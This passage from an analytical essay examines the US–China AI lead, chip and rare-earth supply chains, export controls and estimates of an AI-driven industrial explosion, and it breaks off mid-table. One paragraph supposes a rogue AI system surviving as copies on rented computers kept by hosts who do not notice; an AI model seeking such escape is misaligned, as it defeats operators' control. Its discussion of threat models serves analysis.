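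RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies a similar idea to the present, describing competition between the United States and China as a marathon of diffusion where others see a sprint to AGI. By this standard, a lead in inventing models may not be the lead that matters. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. An American lead in research therefore does not guarantee that American companies will use American models.

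Ding has only three main cases, and they concern economic growth over 30 to 50 years. They are strong evidence that inventing a technology does not automatically make a country the richest power. But they provide little evidence about whether a state could use a brief lead to disarm its rivals, which would not require spreading AI through its farms and hospitals first. The engineers Ding emphasizes might also matter less if AI systems could do the work of installing AI.

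### The gap between AI developers

The best American models have been ahead of the best Chinese ones since 2023. Researchers measure the gap as the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses CAISI's own tests, some of them secret so that developers cannot train on the answers. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports an earlier CAISI result.

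Others compare open-weight models with closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only skill in finding and exploiting software flaws.

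| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American, overall | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Digital Watch, April 2026 tests | DeepSeek V4 and American, overall | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American, cyber | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed, overall | 4 months on average |
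| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Some analysts think the gap nearly disappeared in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports estimates that the model could cut the American lead to weeks. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce) cites rankings in which only two newer American models beat it. *On Kimi K3* argues that the model does better on benchmarks than in practice, and offers a guess that it is about six months behind.

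*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI, reports that the best American models achieved full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a lagging model can still be dangerous to a poorly defended network.

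Estimates in percentages make the gap look smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October report in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent, close to the 2.7 percent that The Next Web cites from Stanford. Such figures depend heavily on the test. On CAISI's run of a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9. These scores were close because both models had nearly reached the maximum. On CAISI's secret test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview scored 80.1.

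Estimates of the lead in months depend on how models are compared, because capabilities jump with each release. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching a Chinese model to the American one just above it or just below it gives two different estimates, and drawing smooth trend lines gives a third. Companies also use their newest models internally before release, so comparing released models can miss part of the leader's advantage. Four to eight months is a fair summary of the lead for released models in 2026, but the lead may be longer in cyber operations and for unreleased models.

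### What narrows the gap and what may widen it

For years, the easiest way for rivals to catch up was to read published research. Most of the basic methods behind today's models appeared in open papers, and Chinese laboratories now publish many of the improvements. These laboratories have also had to work with less computing power, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts credit part of their progress to greater efficiency.

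Rivals also catch up partly through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Osmonbekov reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, and the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on it. The committee was arguing for tougher measures against China, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much distillation contributed.

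Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because the student model learns mainly what the teacher model's answers show. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. This is plausible, since American companies block many requests for exploits, which leaves fewer answers to imitate. Even so, The Decoder reports that the British institute estimated that open models lag by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

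Stealing the leader's weights would close the gap at once, at least until the leader's next model. Hiring researchers is slower but also brings know-how that the weights don't include. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. China also has many companies to hire them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, so a lead over any one Chinese company does not guarantee a lead over the rest.

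The United States can try to widen the gap by limiting China's access to advanced chips, and its companies can try to do so by keeping their methods secret and blocking distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested in late November that such pressure could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. But a company that withholds its best model to protect it from distillation loses the revenue and the wide use that Ding considers decisive.

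### Whether a lead of months could be enough

AI that does AI research might widen the gap more than any of these. Suppose the leader reaches a level of AI that makes its own research k times as fast, and the follower reaches the same level L months later. In those L months the leader makes kL months of progress at the old pace. The follower's research then speeds up too, so the gap stops growing:

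capability gap = kL months of ordinary progress

time gap = L months

Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, which means progress at least 10 times as fast as usual. At 10 times the ordinary pace, his leads of one to three years would be worth 10 to 30 years of ordinary progress, similar to the 20-to-30-year gap he sees in the Gulf War. The leads researchers measured in 2026 are much shorter. At the same pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years. For it to be worth 20 years, research would have to move at 40 times the ordinary pace, and a four-month lead would require 60 times.

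The formula leaves out two possibilities. If each new AI speeds up research more than the last, k keeps rising, and the leader's advantage can grow far beyond these figures. If the follower can distil or steal the leader's models as they appear, its research speeds up earlier and the gap shrinks.

Models may already be improving somewhat faster. Epoch AI's index rose 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, or about 1.4 points a month. Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026, open models have trailed closed ones by an average of eight points and four months, which implies about two points a month. This is a rough inference from averages, and the increase could be due to larger computers just as easily as to AI researchers. Still, it supports the remark in *On Kimi K3* that the gap now spans fewer months but the months are "denser".

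AI systems can do some research very quickly. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a new way to train AI models has to be tested on expensive chips, and its designers often have to judge whether a small improvement will last at a larger scale.

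Direct tests of whether AI can do AI research had weaker results that year. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, describes a test of whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Newer models have since replaced those used in both tests, and a few tasks cannot represent the work of a whole laboratory.

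In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind leader, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Neither statement suggests a 10-fold speed-up, let alone a 40-fold one, and the two are compatible if AI now does work that would otherwise have required more staff, or if the effect is recent.

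That could change quickly, and the companies would probably notice first. But a constant speed-up, however large, would not change the time gap. A leader six months ahead would have six months to use its advantage before the follower had the same AI, about an eighth as long as the American nuclear monopoly lasted.

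## What today's AI lead depends on

A leader in AI can lose its advantage if suppliers stop selling to it, even while its rivals are behind. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, owns no chip factories and relies on companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The finished chips also need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

### From lithography to the power grid

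| Step | Main suppliers | Main locations | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, with German and American parts | Yes, a single maker |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mostly South Korea | Yes, three makers |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | No |
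| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, Hyundai | Europe, South Korea, North America | No, but years of waiting |
| Grid power | Local utilities | Near the data centre | Locally |

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. A laser produces this light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and mirrors from the German firm Zeiss direct the light. ASML makes the light source in San Diego, which gives the American government some say over who can buy the machines. ASML (2026) expects to have capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to add 30 percent in 2027. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that this will still be too few, and that some customers are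 already asking about orders for 2030.

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the calculations. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that by April 2026 large technology companies were competing fiercely for TSMC's newest production lines. TSMC has factories in Arizona, but in 2025 the AI chips they made still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

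Packaging joins the logic chip to its memory. In TSMC's CoWoS method, the two sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with wiring too dense for ordinary packaging. Epoch AI estimates that four American chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic chips. AI companies could therefore have outbid phone makers for more logic chips, but there was little packaging capacity or memory left to win from other buyers.

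TSMC has since expanded its packaging. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites forecasts that the packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20 percent to 10 percent during 2026, and argues that memory has become the tighter limit. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, had 50 and 33 percent of the high-bandwidth memory market in the second quarter of 2026, according to SamMobile (2026). China has made more progress in ordinary memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows the Chinese company CXMT rising from 4 to 10 percent of that market in a year.

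Several companies can assemble AI servers, but the servers also need a lot of power. One of Nvidia's racks holds 72 chips and draws about 120 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need about 167 megawatts before cooling, roughly the average use of 140,000 American homes. That power has to come through large transformers, most of which the United States imports. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Because transformers last for decades, the wait slows the construction of new data centres but would affect existing ones only if their transformers were destroyed.

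### How long the chips would last

Large clusters of AI chips break down often. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, or about one every three hours. Problems with the chips and their memory caused about 246 of them (59 percent), a rate of roughly one fault per ten chips per year. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes hardware failures several times an hour on a larger system. Google's software kept training with fewer chips at about 97 percent of normal speed and lost only tens of seconds each time.

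Many of these faults end with a restart or a repair, so one in ten is probably too high an estimate of permanent losses. If a fraction f of the chips fails for good each year and no replacements arrive, an owner that starts with N₀ chips has

N = N₀(1 − f)ᵗ

left after t years. The table applies this to a made-up fleet of 100,000 chips. The last column assumes a rival that starts with the same number and doubles its fleet every year.

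| Years without supplies | Left at 3% loss a year | Left at 10% loss a year | Rival's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97,000 | 90,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 91,000 | 73,000 | 800,000 |
| 5 | 86,000 | 59,000 | 3,200,000 |

Even at the higher loss rate, the chip fleet takes more than six years to shrink by half. But after three years the owner has only 9 percent as many chips as its rival at that rate, or 11 percent at the lower one. An actor cut off from new chips would fall behind mainly because others kept buying, long before its own chips stopped working. Better algorithms could let it do more with the chips it had, though its rivals might find the same improvements.

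The example assumes that chips fail at a steady rate and that everything around them keeps working. Power supplies, cooling pumps, network switches and optical cables also fail, and as with Iran's F-14s, the scarcest part limits how much of the fleet can run. An owner that expected an embargo could run 80,000 chips and store the other 20,000 as spares, which would cover losses of 10 percent a year for two and a half years. Big cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, mainly because newer ones are a better buy by then. Many AI chips from 2020 were still in use five years later.

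### What a chip factory needs

A chip factory would stop much sooner than a data centre if both lost their suppliers. It uses up gases, chemicals and spare parts every day. A wafer takes about three months to go through more than a thousand steps, and a fault at any of them can spoil months of work. The factory also relies on the companies that made its machines to maintain them. In the third quarter of 2026, €3.3 billion of ASML's €11.7 billion in sales came from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold.

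Two Chinese memory companies lost their foreign engineers at different stages of production. In October 2018, the United States barred American firms from supplying Fujian Jinhua, which was about to begin mass production. Foreign engineers left within days, and its factory was idle within months. YMTC was already producing in volume when it lost its American engineers in 2022. It cut staff, then expanded again with more Chinese equipment. An organisation that has already learned to run its machines has a better chance of replacing the foreign engineers who taught it, as the contrast between the Afghan Black Hawk crews and China's nuclear programme also suggests.

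The Iran war of 2026 tested how chip factories cope with a shortage of helium, which they use to cool wafers and flush out machines and which has no good substitute. On 28 February Iranian strikes shut a Qatari plant that supplied about 30 percent of the world's helium. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* predicted that the loss would affect chip factories within weeks. Ten weeks later, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reported little effect, because TSMC recycles 80 to 90 percent of its helium, has several suppliers and holds large stocks.

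Recycling matters so much partly because helium is hard to store. IDTechEx, a market research firm, reports that containers leak about 1 percent a day. Suppose a factory has enough helium for 30 days of ordinary use and gets no deliveries. Use and leakage would empty its tanks in 26 days without recycling, or in 110 days with 85 percent recycling. Recycling can get a factory through a shortage lasting months, but the factory still needs new supplies eventually. Other producers also helped by continuing to sell helium. The United States produced more of it than Qatar in 2025, according to figures in Mexico Business News' *War in Iran Cuts Global Helium Supply, Hits Chip Production* (2026). No other company could replace ASML in the same way.

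### Turning software into physical power

The United States leads in software, while China leads in most of the industries needed for software to act in the physical world. *The AI Race Enters the Physical World*, an essay by Beniamino Irdi for the German Marshall Fund (2026), describes two paths for AI. One extends today's language models, and there the United States has better chips, more cloud computing and more private money. The other leads to machines that can sense and act, and China has more of the factories needed to build them.

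| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Share of world manufacturing, 2024 | About 17% | About 28% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 |
| Share of merchant ship tonnage built, 2024 | About 0.1% | More than half |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | 4,400 TWh | 10,000 TWh |
| Generating capacity added, 2024 | About 50 GW | About 430 GW |
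| Share of rare-earth refining | A few percent | Over 90% |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. The investment figures leave out state funding, which matters more in China. Much of China's new generating capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night. American yards build few merchant ships but some of the world's most advanced submarines. The United States can also narrow the industrial gap by buying ships from South Korea and robots from Japan, both allies, as long as those countries choose to sell.

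The drone industry shows how China's advantages reinforce one another. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's civilian drones, and many drones built elsewhere use Chinese motors, batteries and magnets. In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio had good software and a factory in California, but its batteries came from China, so it had to ration them to one per drone and expected to wait until the following spring for new suppliers.

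Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used to make the small, powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and robots. Many countries have the ores, but China's strength is separating the metals and making the magnets, which requires costly, polluting plants that take years to build. If an American AI designed a better robot, the robot would still need magnets for every joint.

### American controls on chips

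The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules. It also got the Netherlands to withhold EUV machines. Chinese companies still built good models, which trailed American ones by four to eight months in 2026, but the controls limited how many chips China could make. In June 2025, the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was making millions. Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine by 2025, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

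Chinese companies adapted by writing more efficient software, buying smuggled chips and using chips abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that companies unable to buy a chip legally could still rent time on one in another country. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the weaker chips Nvidia was still allowed to sell, so that buyers would choose Chinese ones instead.

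American policy then went back and forth. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not the newest. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the resulting rule, which took effect in January 2026. Officials would consider sales case by case if the exporter could show, among other things, that American customers had enough chips. The chips went through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

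These sales ended within a year. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced in November that it had stopped, without saying why or for how long. At about $30,000 a chip, that quarter's sales would be about 80,000 chips. The halt doesn't remove those chips, which could run for years.

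At about the same time, the United States closed off much of Chinese companies' access to rented computing abroad. A rule of 16 November restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, because buyers there might pass the chips on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule's full effect will not show before 2027.

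Washington could also apply pressure by restricting repairs, but so far it has mostly not done so. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the controls, lets genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance does not define which operators count as genuine.

### Chinese controls on rare earths

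China's controls took effect much faster. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths. Its rare-earth magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week. The United States retaliated by restricting chip-design software and aircraft-engine parts. Within weeks the two governments agreed to ease both sets of restrictions, and by late summer magnet exports had recovered.

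In October 2025 China announced much wider export controls, which also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. After the Chinese and American presidents met, it suspended these controls for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The licences introduced in April 2025 remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also suspended until 27 January a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. But its ban on sales to American military users remains, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026).

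The United States has started to build its own supply of rare-earth magnets. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company plans to have the capacity to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year after a new factory opens in 2028. China exported about 58,000 tonnes in 2024 and used far more at home.

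China's magnet controls worked faster than America's chip controls because a car factory holds a few weeks of magnets and stops when they run out, while a data centre can keep using old chips for years. China's controls were therefore better for forcing a quick concession, and America's were better for slowing a rival's growth. Both also gave the other side a reason to build substitutes, which weakens the controls over time. Magnets are probably easier to replace than EUV chipmaking machines, since the chemistry is well known and the main obstacles are cost and time.

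### What each actor would lose first

If China stopped selling to the United States, American factories that make cars, drones and missiles would be hit first, within weeks or months. Losing Taiwan and South Korea as suppliers would cut off most new AI chips. The United States could still power and repair most of its existing data centres for years, so its AI would keep working while its ability to build things with that AI shrank. If China took the lead, it would have plenty of motors, ships and electricity, but if foreign suppliers cut it off, it would first lose parts and service for its chip factories.

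An AI company could lose access to its computers within hours. The leading AI laboratories rent much of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can close an account. A company with its own data centres usually still depends on the local grid, and backup generators commonly hold fuel for only a day or two. Its government could also order its staff to stop work. Someone else would probably take control of the data centres long before the chips wore out, so chip wear would hardly matter.

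An AI system acting alone would first lose access to its servers, which their operators could cut off within minutes if they noticed what it was doing. Copies on other computers might survive, but they would need money to rent those computers and hosts who did not know or did not mind what they were running. Software like Google's can work around a broken chip without human help, but a technician still has to replace the chip.

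### Why suppliers might keep selling

All this assumes that suppliers would refuse to sell, but a leader has ways to persuade them. Four American designers bought nearly all the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Suppliers such as TSMC and SK Hynix could not easily replace customers of that size, just as the designers could not easily replace them. TSMC's factories also use American machines and design software, so a Taiwanese embargo would soon hurt Taiwan. And Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for protection against their neighbours.

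Better AI would give the leader more to offer its suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a White House paper, describes a policy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". A country that ran its hospitals, factories and air defences on American AI would risk losing the use of all of them if it stopped exporting chips or memory to the United States. Each supplier might also fear that if it alone cut off exports, another would replace it as a favoured partner. Fear of the Aztecs kept Tlaxcala on Cortés's side in a similar way.

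The argument that suppliers will keep selling to the leader is strong for allies, if the leader seems likely to remain a good customer. It is weaker for a rival. China sells rare earths to the United States but has kept its export licences in place and extended the trade truce only two months at a time, so it can stop again when it has a reason. Even allies might refuse to sell if they believed the leader would soon no longer need them, because they would then lose their bargaining power. But they would have to act early and together, on uncertain evidence, and give up their largest market. Meanwhile, a leader that kept its plans secret could go on buying from them as usual.

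## Whether AI could build its own industrial base

A leader in AI would stop depending on suppliers if machines under its control could make everything it now buys, including chips, magnets, power stations and more machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar present as a rough research note, describes how such an industrial explosion might happen.

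### Three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones. It watches what they do, corrects them and redesigns the work of whole factories. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that office workers who lost their jobs to AI might double the number of manual workers. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level, which they think is possible within a few years. The estimate covers only labour, and a car factory with perfect workers would still need about ten times as much steel to make ten times as many cars.

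In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A whole network of mines, mills and factories must be able to build another such network, but no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long this would take. First, American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it could replace its own capital in about two years, or perhaps one if it ran day and night under better management. Second, a $100,000 humanoid robot doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, though building new factories for the robots lengthens this to about a year.

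The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things can reproduce quickly. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time. These comparisons show that fast replication is physically possible, but not that machines replicating this fast could also build industrial infrastructure such as power stations. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult such technologies would be to develop.

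Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-driven industrial growth to begin later than the rapid gains in software, because physical jobs are more varied than AI research and there is less recorded data on how people do them. They also expect it to go more slowly. The efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes one to four years to improve as much. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to build millions of robots.

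If they are right, a leader would have far better software for some time before it had its own industrial base, and would still need its suppliers until then. A rival with more factories might overtake it. Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill ask in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

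### How fast machines could build machines

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI and robots can do all the work production requires, but that technology otherwise stays the same.

His data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The row for aluminium, for example, shows how much of it aircraft makers, car makers and builders use. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. The US government compiles detailed tables from a survey held every five years, and the latest, for 2017, cover 402 industries. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

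The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. In a made-up economy with two industries, each machine contains half a tonne of steel. A machine factory needs one machine for every machine it makes in a year, and a steelworks needs two machines for every tonne of steel. Making 100 machines a year therefore takes 100 machines in the factories and another 100 in the steelworks to produce the 50 tonnes of steel. This stock of 200 machines produces 100 more each year, a growth rate of 50 percent. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, 20 of the new machines are replacements and growth falls to 40 percent.

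With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every industry's output. A gives the materials each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the stock of buildings and equipment it needs. The last term is the new equipment required for every industry to grow at the rate g. Only one mix of industries lets them all grow at the same rate, and that rate is the maximum growth rate.

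Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, applies this to the 398 industries it can match across the tables. It adds the cost of replacing people, assuming that a $30,000 robot body working around the clock does the work of about four people, and that a $425,000 share of a data centre does the mental work of about 130. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years as the series adds each complication.

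| Included in the calculation | Today's working hours | Nearly round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without workers to staff them. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment.

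The energy figure may be optimistic. In the series' models of a grid powered entirely by nuclear plants, or by solar panels with four hours of battery storage, growth is much slower than in the third row, with a doubling time of about a year and a half before counting construction delays. Binder agrees in a reply to a reader that four hours of storage would not be enough.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that growth could be faster. Robots need no offices or canteens, and an economy growing this fast should build cheap machines that wear out early. Older methods also become attractive again when labour costs almost nothing. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used many more workers than a modern one but less machinery. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months. That estimate relies partly on an AI model's guesses about how far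 each type of equipment could be simplified, which no measurements support.

Economic theory supports the general result. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several kinds of growth model and concludes that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, even if people still did all the research.

### The first years

The American economy's mix of industries is far from the fastest-growing one. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of its output, compared with 17 percent in Binder's mix. In the two-industry example, if 150 of the 200 machines were in steelworks, the factories could make only 50 machines in the first year, however much steel they had.

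The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from one mix to the other while people keep consuming as much as they do now. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities, which Binder treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, take about four years to double and about two more to double again. The number of robots reaches tens of millions within a few years. Prices of physical goods rise at first because investors bid against everyone else for machines and builders, and factories may hire more people for a time.

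Binder writes that "a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production", which is correct once output doubles every year. But in his model, energy output cannot double in the first two years. If both sides began at the same size, a leader with a two-year head start would therefore have less than twice its rival's energy output when the rival started. At the 2.2-year doubling time in the table, the leader would never produce more than about 1.9 times as much as the rival. The head start also begins only at full automation, which may come much later than a lead in AI models.

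### Imports and single-source machines

The growth-rate calculation treats the economy as closed to trade. The model of the first years keeps net exports fixed and assumes that all additional production comes from home. Both estimate how fast a country could grow if it could make everything in its tables. They don't show that the United States could make all of it, because the tables record spending on foreign machines but not whether anyone at home knows how to build them.

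Binder did a similar calculation for 18 rich countries and found similar growth rates, so his result does not depend on anything peculiar to American industry. But those countries trade with one another, and each relies on machines made only in one of the others.

In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, readers suggested chips as the most likely bottleneck. Binder replied that chipmaking is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could build much more of it and start early enough to allow for the long lead times. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. ASML's lithography machines are one example. At the growth rate ASML plans for 2027, its capacity would take more than two and a half years to double. A leader under embargo would first have to learn to make the machines. As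 another reader noted, it could use older types of chip for many robots, but it would need more chips and more electricity to get the same computing power.

Raw materials look easier. The series estimates that mining copper for an economy ten times as large would take about three times as much equipment per tonne, and aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. Dysprosium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets, comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Binder proposes mining 50 to 100 times as much rare earth as the dysprosium needed and discarding the rest. A fast-growing economy could afford this, but a country without separation plants would have to build them first.

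### Building time, permits and human tasks

Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. A year spent building a factory sets an economy back little if output doubles every 20 years, but by a full doubling if output doubles every year. In Binder's round-the-clock case, delays averaging four to six months lengthen the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four. He thinks robot crews could match the 168 days it took to build Tesla's Shanghai car factory. Some steps, such as letting concrete harden or processing a wafer, take a minimum amount of time no matter who does them.

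The faster estimates in the third part also exclude all permitting time and waiting lists. They include three months for making a large transformer, although American buyers have been waiting more than two years for one. Binder argues that a waiting list reflects a shortage of factories, which a growing economy would correct. This is reasonable for the long run, but a leader would face the waiting lists during the years when it was trying to end its dependence on suppliers.

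He argues that regulation would delay automation but not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, another would take the business, and if the United States refused them, China would gain a much larger industrial base. This argument is more useful for predicting where automated industry would grow than how soon. It is strongest for military rivals, which have often suspended ordinary rules in wartime.

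Some tasks may still need people. Growiec's formal model in *Automation, Partial and Full* shows that automating only part of a complex job raises demand for human work in the rest, so scarce human work limits growth until machines can do everything. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before reaching that limit. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, during which AI might learn the last tasks. This assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining work. If that work were servicing lithography machines, a few thousand specialists would set the limit, and millions of former drivers and clerks could do little to help until they were trained.

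These analyses don't establish whether full automation will happen. Vasco Grilo wrote in a comment on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. Binder says that today's AI is not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

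### How fast robot production could grow

In Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work and that buyers will pay for as many as factories can make. They assume that people still run the factories, and they do not consider robots that build robots.

The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and publicity. That number had been doubling every six months, though from almost nothing. The world also made about 570,000 robotic arms, whose production doubles about every eight years. To judge how much a surge in demand can speed up production, Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth in output before and after six earlier surges.

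| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
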